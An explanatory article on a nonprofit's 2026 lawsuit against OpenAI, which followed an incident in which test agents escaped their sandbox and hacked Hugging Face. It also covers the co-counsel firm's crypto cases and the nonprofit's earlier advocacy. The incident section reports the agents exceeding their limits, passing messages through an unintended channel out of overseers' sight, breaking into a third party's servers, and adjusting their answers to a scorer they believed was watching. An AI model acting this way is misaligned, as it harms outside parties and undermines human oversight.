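# Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Gerstein Harrow as litigants against OpenAI

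## The July 2026 hack and the lawsuit in outline

On 29 September 2026, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York nonprofit, sued OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, in a California state court. The law firm Gerstein Harrow is working on the case with LASST's own lawyers. The dispute goes back to July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into the servers of another company, Hugging Face. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks on a computer with little or no human direction. OpenAI accepts that its agents did this and has published a long account of the incident, but it rejects the lawsuit.

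Hugging Face runs a website where developers publish AI models, datasets and small applications for others to use. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, wrote that it had more than 18 million users and more than 3 million models (Huang, 2026). Nvidia announced on 3 September 2026, between the hack and the lawsuit, that it had agreed to buy the company for about $12.9 billion. The site also holds about half a million datasets. They include material for testing AI models, some of it private, and this material drew OpenAI's agents to the site.

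Most of what outsiders know about the break-in comes from two reports that appeared on 26 August 2026. One is OpenAI's technical report, which includes a minute-by-minute log. The other is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026). Two of the three work for METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the third is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR (2026) published the full text, which is 91 pages long, compared with 37 for OpenAI's report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

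### What OpenAI was testing

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent must break into a target program through one specified flaw and bring back a hidden string of characters as proof. According to METR, the instructions prohibited any other route. This made the task impossible for many of the agents, as ExploitGym's designers estimate that about 30 to 40 per cent of the targets cannot be broken into through the specified flaw.

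OpenAI ran the tests in sandboxes, isolated computing environments that were not supposed to have open internet access. The agents could reach one shared service, an internal copy of the software store Artifactory, from which they installed packages. OpenAI had also switched off its classifiers, the filters that keep its commercial models from high-risk hacking, to measure what the models could do without them.

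Two models took part. An unreleased research model did most of the damage. OpenAI had trained it for several things, including persistence and collaboration between agents. The other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, is available to the public, but with safeguards on. METR attributes about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack to the research model.

### From the first escape to the disclosure

The trouble started well before July, in training runs unrelated to ExploitGym. In mid-May, by OpenAI's account, agents that lacked a file they needed began leaving notes for one another in Artifactory, which nobody had intended as a channel for them. By 26 May, agents had exploited a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet without authorisation. At about that time, an OpenAI team noticed some of the notes and some of the unauthorised access.

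A month later, on 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator control of Artifactory. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and responders traced the activity to the test. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it.

The agents then sent so much traffic through Artifactory that it crashed late on 4 July. Responders investigating the outage on 5 July found the administrator-level break-in and took the system offline. OpenAI spent that day and the next on fixes, reported the flaw to Artifactory's maker, JFrog, and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July. OpenAI concedes in its report that the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the agents' shared channel, which both reports call the message board, or see why it mattered.

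The fixes worked only briefly. The earliest runs that METR examined began at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July. According to OpenAI's log, an agent was on the public internet about three hours later, at 00:06 UTC on 8 July. Agents also set up a new message board that day.

On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face users' login credentials exposed online and posted them to the board. OpenAI counts 14 credentials, METR mentions two working ones, and neither explains the difference. Early in the morning of 11 July, agents combined this access with weaknesses in Hugging Face's own software to extract confidential data from its servers. By the afternoon they were running their own commands on those servers, and overnight they spread through the company's systems. By the time Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July, they had run code on 41 of the units that process datasets for its live service and had copied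 four private code repositories.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials. The company had found no evidence of tampering with the models and datasets that the public uses.

OpenAI had not yet connected the Hugging Face intrusion with its own tests when it contacted the company as a customer on 17 July to find out whether the intruder had touched OpenAI's data. On 19 July an alert warned staff that agents were moving through OpenAI's own infrastructure, and they began shutting ExploitGym down. The link emerged on 20 July, when responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them while dealing with the intrusion. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

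### How firm the figures are

Wijk and colleagues counted roughly 1,200 agents that used the message board between 8 and 13 July, about 700 of which joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files over the board in that time. The attackers were a small minority of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched, but over 90 per cent of the 533 agents already active on the board when the attack took off joined in.

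The remaining figure, "under 13 hours", comes from OpenAI. It is the time the agents took to go from running code in one part of Hugging Face's system to holding administrator-level access across several clusters of machines. The whole operation took longer, since the agents had the users' credentials from 10 July and continued until 13 July.

The head counts are estimates, though probably good ones. The investigators had a copy of the message board and about 1,300 agent transcripts. They drew 100 messages at random, looked for the agents that had written them, and concluded that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board. Because of small gaps in the transcripts, they could read only a little over 90 per cent of that activity. Most transcripts were so long that the team used AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the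 two models in the attack, for much of the reading, and METR could not rule out that the model had misled them. OpenAI also set the period under study and could remove non-public information. The investigators took no payment from OpenAI and state that, except where they flag it, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

Wijk and colleagues found that the agents went into Hugging Face mainly for clues about how an automated scorer worked. This corrects OpenAI's first explanation, posted on 21 July, that the agents were after the solutions to the test (OpenAI, 2026). Many agents had already worked out how to produce the answers. Their written reasoning shows that they held back because they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained the wrong way. OpenAI was not using such a scorer, so the agents could have submitted their answers and received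 full marks.

There is much less independent evidence about what people at OpenAI knew. The METR team's remit did not cover the company's safeguards, its handling of the incident or the events of May. The team had not seen OpenAI's report before publication and did not check it. The account of missed warnings in May, June and early July therefore comes largely from OpenAI itself. The company may have left things out, but it would find it hard to deny what it included. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarized the technical report as showing that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI said more mildly that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

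### What LASST alleges and what it wants

LASST's complaint is the document that opened its civil lawsuit against OpenAI. It sets out what LASST believes happened, which laws it thinks OpenAI broke and what it wants the court to do. It is one side's version, and OpenAI can contest both the facts and the law.

LASST takes much of its narrative directly from the two August reports, as long quotations in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) show. The dates, the 700 agents and the 13 hours all appear there, and OpenAI would have trouble disputing most of the narrative.

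The contested part is OpenAI's state of mind. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) quotes LASST's complaint, which alleges that the agents "knowingly" entered Hugging Face's systems without permission and that OpenAI employees or officers caused this "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* describes the allegation more bluntly, as a claim that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were running amok without proper safeguards.

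Neither August report establishes that. OpenAI's report shows that some of its staff knew about earlier escapes, and that the company restarted the tests two days after finding a serious one. It does not show that anyone at OpenAI knew of the Hugging Face intrusion while it was happening, and the company says it discovered the intrusion on 20 July. Whether knowledge of the earlier escapes is enough is a legal question, and much of the case may depend on the answer.

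LASST filed the complaint in San Francisco Superior Court, a state trial court (ABC News, *AI safety group sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026). LASST is the plaintiff and acts as its own counsel alongside Gerstein Harrow. The defendants are OpenAI Group PBC, which runs the business, and the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit above it. LASST sues under California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. It argues that OpenAI's conduct was unfair, and also unlawful because it broke the state's computer crime law, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act (CDAFA). It also relies on AB 316, a California law in force since 1 January 2026, which bars a defendant from arguing that its AI caused the harm autonomously. LASST asks for an injunction and its legal fees. It does not ask for damages, according to Constantin's *OpenAI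 lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (2026). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

An injunction is a court order to do or stop doing something, and a party that disobeys one risks punishment for contempt of court. LASST wants an injunction that forbids OpenAI from knowingly accessing computers without authorisation, whether directly or through agents it develops or uses. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told Lotz that an injunction would give OpenAI and the rest of the industry a reason to change how they develop AI. LASST argues that the order is needed because the agents will probably break out again, and it lists other incidents that came to light after July.

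To get that far, LASST needs standing, the right to bring the case at all. A plaintiff usually must have suffered an injury of its own, and Hugging Face, whose servers the agents broke into, is not a party to the suit. According to the passages that Bot Mutiny quotes, LASST claims that its staff lost dozens of hours they would have spent on other projects because they were explaining the hack to audiences that included regulators and the public. They had held three briefings by the time of the filing. This injury is small compared with the hack itself, which makes it an obvious point for OpenAI to attack.

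The suit has a reputation as the first of its kind, but that description needs qualifying. Constantin cites a CNBC report that no earlier public case seems to have tried to hold an AI developer responsible for what its rogue systems did. This claim doesn't cover settlements and arbitrations that outsiders never see. It is also limited to rogue systems, and OpenAI was already in court over its technology. Lotz notes that Florida's attorney general had asked a court only the day before to temporarily stop the company from developing it further. A suit over agents that broke into a third party's systems without anyone telling them to does seem new. Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, also used the words "possibly the first of its kind" in a statement that OpenAI published with its July notice, but that was about the hack, two months before LASST sued.

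## Gerstein Harrow before the OpenAI case

Gerstein Harrow, the law firm working with LASST on the OpenAI suit, is named after Charles Gerstein and Jason Harrow. According to the firm's web page *Our Work*, Gerstein came to the firm from Civil Rights Corps, a nonprofit that litigates over abuses in the criminal justice system, where he was an attorney. Harrow came from Equal Citizens, a nonprofit that campaigns for electoral reform, where he was chief counsel. He has also handled appeals for New York State and argued before the US Supreme Court.

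The firm still brings civil rights cases, including for people whom the police have hurt or illegally detained. It also joins other law firms on cases that raise new or difficult questions, and the OpenAI suit fits that description. Its best-known work is against the cryptocurrency industry, and it claims to have built the country's leading private practice of that kind. The page lists no work on AI.

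The crypto cases are therefore the best guide to how the firm operates. In them, the firm applies old rules about partnerships, lotteries and securities to businesses that ran partly or wholly outside any registered company. Many of them were decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs. A DAO is a group that runs a business through software and votes. It issues tradable tokens that let holders propose decisions and vote on them. Most DAOs never register as a company, so a customer who loses money may have nobody obvious to sue.

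### The partnership argument against bZx

In November 2021 a hacker emailed a malicious Word document to a developer at bZx, a service for lending and trading cryptocurrency. When the developer opened it, the hacker gained the keys to customers' funds on two of the three blockchains (shared digital ledgers) that bZx used, and stole about $55 million. Gerstein Harrow represented nineteen customers who had lost a total of $1.7 million and sued for negligence. Their case, *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO*, led to a 2023 decision by the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California that was apparently the first on whether the token holders of a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO) could be liable as partners for its negligence.

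The customers alleged that bZx had told them never to worry about hackers, although hackers had already robbed it three times in 2020. The DAO approved a compensation plan after the theft, but the customers estimated it would take thousands of years to repay them in full.

They had trouble finding someone who had to pay. Until August 2021, a limited liability company called bZeroX controlled the business, and the owners of such a company normally risk only what they have put into it. The founders, Kyle Kistner and Tom Bean, then transferred control and about $80 million in assets to the DAO and dissolved the company. The hack happened less than three months later.

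Gerstein Harrow argued that the founders had unintentionally replaced a company with a partnership. In California, people who carry on a business for profit as co-owners are partners, whether or not they intend to be, unless they set up a corporation or some other formal entity. Each partner is normally liable for all of the partnership's debts. If the token holders were partners, the customers could sue any of them for the whole loss.

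To prove this, the customers had to show that the DAO was an association of at least two people, that it ran a business for profit, and that its members were co-owners. The defendants contested co-ownership but did not seriously dispute that many people held tokens or that bZx made money from lending and trading. The customers pointed out that token holders could vote on hiring and policy, and on paying the DAO's money out to themselves, much as a company pays a dividend. The defendants replied that these powers were too narrow to make anyone an owner, and that nobody had agreed to share profits, let alone losses.

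Judge Burns sided with the customers. A partner need not control the whole business, and under California case law an agreement to share profits usually implies an agreement to share losses. Anyone who held a token was therefore a partner. The complaint did not state outright that Kistner or the investors held tokens, but Burns inferred it from the allegation that they took part in decisions, which only token holders could do.

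The defendants warned that this would be a "radical expansion" of partnership law, an argument that Kitco's *Crypto collective token holders must face users' claims under California law* (2023) reports in some detail. The worry is reasonable, since on Judge Burns's reading someone with a handful of tokens and no real influence could owe millions. But the founders were poorly placed to make this argument, because Kistner had told the public that the change would make bZx "future-proof". He said that when regulators asked it to comply, the founders could do nothing because they had "given it all to the community". Burns quoted this at length and also relied on a 1931 California decision, which held that courts will not protect partners who want all the advantages of doing business without the liabilities.

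In March 2023 the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California let the negligence claim go ahead against Kistner and two investment firms. It dismissed two of the founders' companies because the complaint did not connect them with any tokens. It also dismissed Bean, even though it found the complaint tied Bean to the partnership. The court did not let the defendants rely on their website's terms of use, because the link to the terms was in small type below at least eighteen other links and customers never had to click to agree.

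In an email to Pettersson of Courthouse News, Harrow called the decision "a strong signal" that courts can hold people accountable when they deliberately avoid incorporating and then lose their customers' money. That is a fair reading, but the decision ruled only on a motion to dismiss, a request to throw out a claim before anyone has tested the evidence. Burns had to assume that all the customers' allegations were true, and did not find that anyone had been negligent or owed them money.

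### Why the PoolTogether case failed

Less than three months later, the firm lost a case more relevant to the OpenAI suit. Its client, Joseph Kent, had sued PoolTogether in 2021, claiming that it was an illegal lottery. Kent had once worked for Senator Elizabeth Warren, according to Blockworks' *PoolTogether class action case dismissed, for now*.

PoolTogether advertised a lottery in which nobody loses. Users deposited cryptocurrency, the software lent it out at interest, and some of the interest went to users whose tickets were drawn at random. Everyone else could withdraw their deposit at any time, but they gave up the interest they might have earned elsewhere.

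Kent deposited ten dollars in October 2021 and another two in January 2022, after the lawsuit had begun. The fees on the two deposits came to about $368, nearly all of it charged by Ethereum, the blockchain that PoolTogether ran on. With fees that high, Kent was clearly not after the prize money, and did not claim to be. According to the complaint, Kent was "gravely concerned" about how much electricity cryptocurrency uses and about how it helps people evade financial regulation and cheat consumers.

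The claim rested on a New York statute that lets anyone who buys a ticket in an illegal lottery recover double the price. Kent wanted to use it on behalf of thousands of other depositors and to recover double the legal fees. PoolTogether had taken in about $122 million, so the sum at stake could have been very large. The defendants included several investment firms and PoolTogether's founder, Leighton Cusack. PoolTogether sold digital collectibles to pay for its defence, according to Axios' *Case against DeFi saving app, PoolTogether, dismissed* (2023).

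A plaintiff in federal court must show a concrete injury, that the defendant caused it, and that a ruling would probably remedy it. In *Kent v. PoolTogether, Inc.*, Block held that Kent had failed to show the last two and so lacked standing. The court therefore did not decide the lottery question.

Kent claimed the lost interest as his injury. Block, a federal judge in Brooklyn, accepted that losing the use of one's money can count as an injury, but only when somebody is wrongly keeping the plaintiff's money. PoolTogether had never promised Kent any interest. It had offered tickets, which Kent received. Kent could have earned interest by lending the money directly but chose not to, so the judge called the loss "a problem of his own making". The fees did not support Kent's claim of injury either, because the defendants had not imposed most of them.

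The remedy also did not match the injury. Under the New York statute, Kent would have received twice the deposits, which Kent had not lost and could withdraw at any time. Kent would not have recovered the missing interest, the only loss Kent claimed. Block considered this mismatch enough on its own to defeat the case.

Block acknowledged that people may deliberately put themselves in a position to sue so that they can test whether a practice is legal. The leading example is *Havens Realty*, a 1982 Supreme Court case about a woman who asked about flats she did not intend to rent. She could sue because the landlord had lied to her about which ones were available, and the law gave her a right to truthful information. Kent had no comparable grievance, and the case failed for that reason rather than because of Kent's motives. Quoting the Supreme Court, Block wrote that federal courts do not have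 "a freewheeling power to hold defendants accountable for legal infractions".

That could be a serious problem for a group like LASST, which also has a cause to promote and only a small injury to point to. However, the requirements that defeated Kent come from Article III of the US Constitution. Block noted that Article III does not bind state courts and left Kent free to bring the claim again in a New York court. Kent's side planned to continue in state court, and Gerstein told Axios through a spokesperson that crypto ventures are not entitled to ignore a law because they dislike it. LASST began its case in a state court, although California has its own standing rules.

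### Compound and Lido

The partnership argument fared better in *Houghton v. Leshner*, which was a securities case rather than a negligence case. People who had bought the tokens of Compound, a cryptocurrency lending service, said the tokens were securities that nobody had registered as US law requires. They wanted their purchases cancelled and their money back. According to a legal memo on Mondaq, the defendants included founders, early investors and advisers, as well as the Compound DAO, which the buyers described as a general partnership. Blockworks' *Securities lawsuit against Compound founders, investors to proceed* reported that the judge refused to dismiss the case, finding it plausible that the defendants had solicited the public to buy the tokens.

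Gerstein Harrow used the same combination in *Samuels v. Lido DAO*, where the *Amended Complaint* (2024) lists Gerstein among the lawyers. Lido pools its users' Ether, the currency of Ethereum, puts it up as collateral to help verify transactions, and keeps a cut of the rewards. According to the plaintiff, it handled more than $30 billion at a time and earned about $50 million a year. Andrew Samuels bought about 132 Lido tokens in spring 2023, sold them at a loss that June, and sued Lido and four of its investors in December.

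American courts could not reach Lido's founders, and the DAO itself did not respond. Eventually a company called Dolphin CL argued that nobody could sue Lido, because it was merely software that ran without human management. *Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Treated as General Partnership for Liability Purposes* (2024), on Eric Goldman's blog, describes Dolphin as "a shadowy entity". California's AB 316 now bars AI developers from arguing that the technology acted on its own, a defense similar to Dolphin's.

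In *Samuels v. Lido DAO*, Chhabria (2024) dismissed the argument that Lido was just software. As the complaint described it, Lido made decisions by vote, kept a treasury and had more than 70 employees, so its actions were those of "an entity run by people". Dolphin had replied that Lido could not have employees because it was not a legal entity, which the judge called circular. Chhabria noted that the investors "do not have the audacity to argue that Lido is just software".

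Samuels's version of the partnership was narrower than the one in the bZx case, covering only token holders with enough of a stake to take a meaningful part in running the business. Chhabria accepted this for the time being and applied it to each of the four investors. Paradigm had guided Lido's development. Andreessen Horowitz had bought $70 million worth of tokens and announced that it would take part in governance. Dragonfly, which had also been a defendant in the PoolTogether case, was "a closer call", but it had voted to let Lido sell it more tokens and said it looked forward to being more active. All three stayed in the case. Chhabria dismissed the fourth, Robot Ventures, because the complaint alleged little more than that it had bought some tokens.

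The investors reasonably objected that a newcomer to an ordinary California partnership needs the consent of every existing partner, whereas anyone could become a Lido token holder by buying tokens on an exchange. Chhabria answered that partners can change this default rule by agreement, even an unspoken one, and that Lido's founders must have done so, since the DAO could not have worked otherwise.

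Samuels bought his tokens on an exchange called Gemini, so he also had to explain how Lido could be liable. The Securities Act of 1933 gives buyers a claim against whoever "offers or sells" an unregistered security, and courts read those words to include soliciting a purchase. Chhabria considered it enough that Lido had advertised its tokens' arrival on new exchanges and encouraged people to buy them in order to vote.

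The Defiant's *California Rules Governance Participants Are Liable for Lido DAO's Actions* reported a complaint from Miles Jennings, general counsel of Andreessen Horowitz's crypto arm, that even posting in a forum could now make someone liable for what other members did. Jennings had an obvious interest, and the investors who stayed in the case had done much more than post in a forum. Still, his fear has some basis, because Chhabria wrote that the evidence might eventually show a partnership of the founders alone or one that included everyone who had ever voted or held a token.

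The firm's approach has been good at getting cases past the early stage in California, but nobody yet knows how these claims would fare at trial. *Key Crypto Class Action Trends And Rulings In 2025* (Donoho, 2025) records that the defendants in both cases later tried to move the disputes into private arbitration. The courts refused because the defendants had litigated for too long before asking. However, DL News pointed out that Chhabria's decision only allows the case to proceed and does not bind other courts. In February 2025, a federal appeals court in New York ruled the other way in a separate case about a decentralised crypto exchange. It held that the people who had merely written the exchange's automated code were not sellers of the tokens that others traded on it. *Sue Or Be Sued* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) reports that, as of September 2025, no court had fully decided on the merits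 whether a DAO can sue or be sued.

### Collecting North Korea's debts

In spring 2026 the firm pursued money that a DAO was holding. On 18 April hackers stole about $292 million in cryptocurrency from Kelp, another crypto service. Investigators linked the theft to a North Korean state-backed group. The security council of Arbitrum, a blockchain network that a DAO governs, froze some 30,766 Ether of the stolen funds, worth about $71 million. The industry hoped to return it to the victims.

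Gerstein represented families with a rival claim. They held three American court judgments against North Korea, from 2010, 2015 and 2016, for its part in killings and terrorism. Unchained puts the unpaid total at more than $877 million before interest. On 1 May Gerstein posted a restraining notice and three writs of execution on Arbitrum's governance forum, according to The Defiant's *Lawyer Attempts to Seize Frozen ETH Linked to Kelp Exploit*. The notice barred the DAO from moving the money. Serving it this way relied on the premise of the partnership cases, that a DAO is an organisation that can receive court orders and must obey them.

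The families' lawyers argued that the frozen Ether was North Korean property, so North Korea's creditors could claim it. Aave, a company affiliated with a large crypto lending market, filed an emergency motion to lift the notice. Its main argument, according to Bankless' *Arbitrum Faces Restraining Order as North Korea Victims Target Seized KelpDAO Funds*, was that thieves do not own what they steal. The objection is strong because creditors can normally collect only from what their debtor owns. The families had waited up to sixteen years for payment from a government that ignores American courts, but the people robbed in April were not responsible for that debt.

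Others in the industry attacked the firm itself. The head of economics at the blockchain project MegaETH, who goes by ImperiumPaper, called Gerstein Harrow "predatory", according to ForkLog. ImperiumPaper also warned that the notice would make it harder to return the stolen funds, and thought it showed why the decision by Arbitrum's council to freeze them had not helped the DAO.

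## LASST from its founding to the dispute over OpenAI's restructuring

LASST came to the OpenAI case from AI safety, unlike Gerstein Harrow, which came from cryptocurrency, and had already spent much of 2025 arguing with OpenAI about who should control the company. Tyler Whitmer, a commercial litigator with more than 15 years' experience, founded the group in 2024, according to AIWI's *LASST*, part of an online guide for AI whistleblowers. LASST is a New York group that sues AI companies in San Francisco, so it helps that Whitmer is a member of the California bar. Whitmer's bar number and a Washington address for LASST appear on the front page of Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), from a later case in which Whitmer is one of the lawyers.

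LASST's stated mission is to make new science and technology safer by legal means. On its Idealist page, *Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology*, it calls itself a small team and names man-made pandemics and AI-induced catastrophes among the disasters it wants to prevent. Vivian Dong signed two of its public statements about OpenAI alongside Whitmer. Ben Rashkovich, its senior counsel, used to be a staff attorney in the Technology Enforcement Division of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), according to Tech Policy Press' *Ben Rashkovich*. That experience is relevant to the 2026 suit because California's UCL resembles the federal law against unfair and deceptive business practices that the FTC enforces.

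Little is public about LASST's funding. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST)* records $150,000 in 2025 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, as the source. Of this, $100,000 was an ordinary grant and $50,000 was a matching pledge, which normally pays out only if the recipient raises money elsewhere, so LASST may have received less than $150,000. LASST also takes small donations online, and one supporter's joint appeal for it and another OpenAI critic had raised $490 from five people. Even the full $150,000 would not pay for many experienced lawyers, which may be one reason LASST has worked with outside law firms.

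### The pathogen briefs

One of LASST's early projects was unrelated to AI but rested on reasoning similar to what it later used against OpenAI. Several groups of plaintiffs had sued on the theory that COVID-19 came from a laboratory in Wuhan, and courts were dismissing their cases. LASST worried that judges, in dismissing weak cases, would write opinions that protected reckless laboratories in the future. It explained in a post about the project that it was not trying to change the results of the existing cases.

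LASST saw a gap in the regulations. A White House policy of May 2024 on research that makes dangerous pathogens more dangerous covered only federally funded work. Another federal programme covered private laboratories, but it applied to a list of known agents and toxins that officials updated every two years, so it might not include a newly created pathogen. LASST concluded that the only legal restraint on much privately funded research was tort law, which lets people sue others for harming them.

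LASST wanted strict liability to cover research on potential pandemic pathogens in laboratories whose biosafety level, a standard measure of precautions on a scale of one to four, was too low for the work. Someone who sues over an injury must usually show that the defendant was careless. Under strict liability, which applies to a few activities that courts consider abnormally dangerous, such as blasting with dynamite, the defendant has to pay for the harm however careful it was.

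LASST filed its first amicus brief in *McKinniss v. EcoHealth Alliance*, a New York case in which the plaintiffs had caught COVID-19 or lost relatives to it. The trial court had dismissed all their claims. It rejected strict liability on the grounds that laboratory accidents are rare, a laboratory is an appropriate place for research, reasonable care can remove the risks, and coronavirus research is extremely valuable to society. LASST feared that later courts would take this reasoning to mean that strict liability can never apply to scientific research.

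The brief asked the appeal court to leave judges room to decide case by case. It argued that accidents are more common than people assume and that the dangers of some pathogen experiments almost certainly outweigh the benefits. The law firm Quinn Emanuel worked on it for free. Marc Lipsitch, Alina Chan and Filippa Lentzos signed it, and all three specialists had served on an international task force on the risks of pathogen research. LASST took no formal position on where COVID-19 came from, though it thought a laboratory origin credible. LASST also stressed that it supports vaccines, because it suspected that politics and anti-vaccine sentiment had motivated some of the lawsuits.

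The trial court's point about care was reasonable. Courts generally reserve strict liability for dangers that care cannot remove, and the plaintiffs themselves had said that proper care would have prevented the release. LASST's proposal has the same problem. A laboratory that handles a pandemic pathogen with too few precautions has arguably been careless, and negligence law already covers carelessness. Strict liability would still make such cases easier to prove, because the injured person would not have to find out which mistake let the pathogen escape.

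LASST takes a similar approach to AI. When regulation does not cover a dangerous activity, it looks for an existing rule that might, and it tries to keep courts from ruling out that approach. LASST writes in its profile on the donation site Every.org that it tracks AI cases to find opportunities to file amicus briefs and precedents for its own lawsuits. Its examples include *Mobley v. Workday*, which dealt with companies' liability for the actions of AI agents they deploy, and *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, on whether the First Amendment protects chatbot output.

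### The whistleblower fund

LASST also runs a legal defence fund for people who report safety problems at AI companies. According to AIWI, the fund is open to current and former employees, contractors and other insiders with legal expenses in the United States. Whistleblowers do not have to show financial need. The fund can also help their supporters, such as journalists and relatives, but takes the supporters' finances into account.

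It pays for legal advice before and after a disclosure, for defence against retaliation and for responding to subpoenas, which are legal demands for documents or testimony. It can also pay for lawsuits that a whistleblower brings to establish a wider principle. It does not cover living costs, personal security or public relations, and it will not support anyone who obtained information by hacking or other illegal means. LASST's lawyers give free, confidential advice and help people find a lawyer of their own.

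The fund could matter to LASST's other work because a case against an AI company may depend on what its staff knew. The 2026 suit against OpenAI is one such case, and most of the evidence of what staff knew is inside the company.

### OpenAI's charity and its business

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit meant to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The nonprofit raised $130.5 million from donors, but by 2019 its leaders had decided that donations could never pay for the computing power they needed.

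OpenAI therefore created a for-profit subsidiary that could take money from investors. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary through a management company the nonprofit wholly owned, and the subsidiary's operating agreement put the mission ahead of any duty to make a profit. Investors' returns were capped, and anything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit. The caps could have been worth a great deal to the public, since OpenAI said in 2019 that, if it succeeded, it expected to create orders of magnitude more value than it would owe its investors and staff.

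In December 2024 OpenAI said it wanted to turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation (PBC). A PBC is a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, which its directors must balance against shareholders' financial interests. Under the plan, the PBC would run the business by itself. The nonprofit would receive shares in it and hire staff for charitable work in areas such as health care, education and science.

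The attorneys general of Delaware and California could block the restructuring. States give their attorneys general the job of suing when a charity's directors misuse its assets, because a charity has no owners who can sue and its beneficiaries are usually too numerous and scattered to do so. Delaware had authority because OpenAI had incorporated the nonprofit there, and California because the charitable assets were there. According to KQED's *Calls Grow for OpenAI to Make Good on Its Promises*, a California deputy attorney general wrote to OpenAI in December 2024, citing clauses in its articles of incorporation that irrevocably dedicate its assets to its charitable purpose.

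### The critics' letters

LASST first became involved through Elon Musk's federal lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who later started the rival company xAI, had sued partly over the conversion. Encode, a small nonprofit that works on AI policy, filed an amicus brief supporting some of Musk's arguments, and LASST says it helped write the brief. OpenAI saw the lawsuit as part of a campaign to destroy it. In its counterclaims, OpenAI (2025) accused Musk of making harassing legal claims and a sham bid for its assets.

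LASST then helped to organise Not for Private Gain, a coalition that wrote to attorneys general Rob Bonta of California and Kathleen Jennings of Delaware on 17 April 2025. The first four names on the letter include Whitmer's, along with those of Page Hedley, who worked at OpenAI in 2017 and 2018, and Sunny Gandhi and Nathan Calvin of Encode. Frazier, Rozenshtein and colleagues (2025), in *Page Hedley and Gad Weiss on OpenAI's Latest Corporate Governance Pivot*, describe Hedley as a co-author. Whitmer probably was too, given the order of the names and LASST's role in the coalition. Fortune counted more than 30 experts among the signatories, nine of them former OpenAI employees. The signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents broke into 15 months later.

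Not for Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (2025) begins by distinguishing building AGI from making sure that it benefits humanity. OpenAI's legal purpose is to ensure that benefit, and building AGI is only one way to pursue it. A nonprofit board can decide that the mission requires the company to slow down or forgo profits. OpenAI's Charter, its statement of principles, also commits it to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first, and to help that project instead. The signatories feared that the directors of a public benefit corporation, who would have to consider shareholders' financial interests, would be much less likely to do any of this.

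The signatories relied heavily on earlier statements by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. In May 2023 Altman had told Congress that OpenAI's unusual structure kept it focused on its mission, and had listed nonprofit control, profit caps and a largely independent board among the reasons. They wanted to know what had changed by September 2024 to make these safeguards obstacles.

They also argued that no sale price could make up for the loss of control, because the nonprofit could not use the money to buy comparable influence over AGI. They compared the plan to a nuclear safety charity selling control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to fund other good works. They doubted that the nonprofit would be paid for control at all, because OpenAI had proposed to exchange the nonprofit's existing economic interest for shares and had put no separate value on control.

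OpenAI publicly justified the plan mainly by saying it needed a conventional structure to compete for investors and staff. The signatories replied that this would help the mission only if humanity was better off with OpenAI reaching AGI before its competitors. They thought the best reason to believe this was the nonprofit's control of OpenAI, which OpenAI wanted to change. They added that OpenAI had broken a promise to give its long-term safety team 20 per cent of its computing power and had reportedly rushed its safety tests.

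The letter asked Bonta and Jennings to question OpenAI about the plan and then stop it. It also asked them to remove any director who had undermined the integrity of the board's decision, and to make sure the board had the staff and money to oversee the business properly.

### OpenAI's partial retreat

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. The business would still become a PBC, in which the nonprofit would hold a large stake. LASST believes its work helped bring this about, which is plausible, though its share of the credit is hard to measure. A separate coalition of nonprofits, foundations and labour leaders had petitioned Bonta in April, Musk's case was under way, and OpenAI said it had made the decision after consulting civic leaders and both attorneys general.

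Not for Private Gain (2025) objected to the new plan in another letter to the attorneys general on 12 May, which both Whitmer and Dong signed. The coalition argued that "control" could mean very little in a PBC. A controlling shareholder can normally choose the directors, and sometimes dismiss them, but it doesn't manage the company. Even directors chosen by the nonprofit would have a legal duty to balance the mission against profit. If the nonprofit dismissed them for favouring profit, their replacements would have the same duty and might feel bound to make the same choice.

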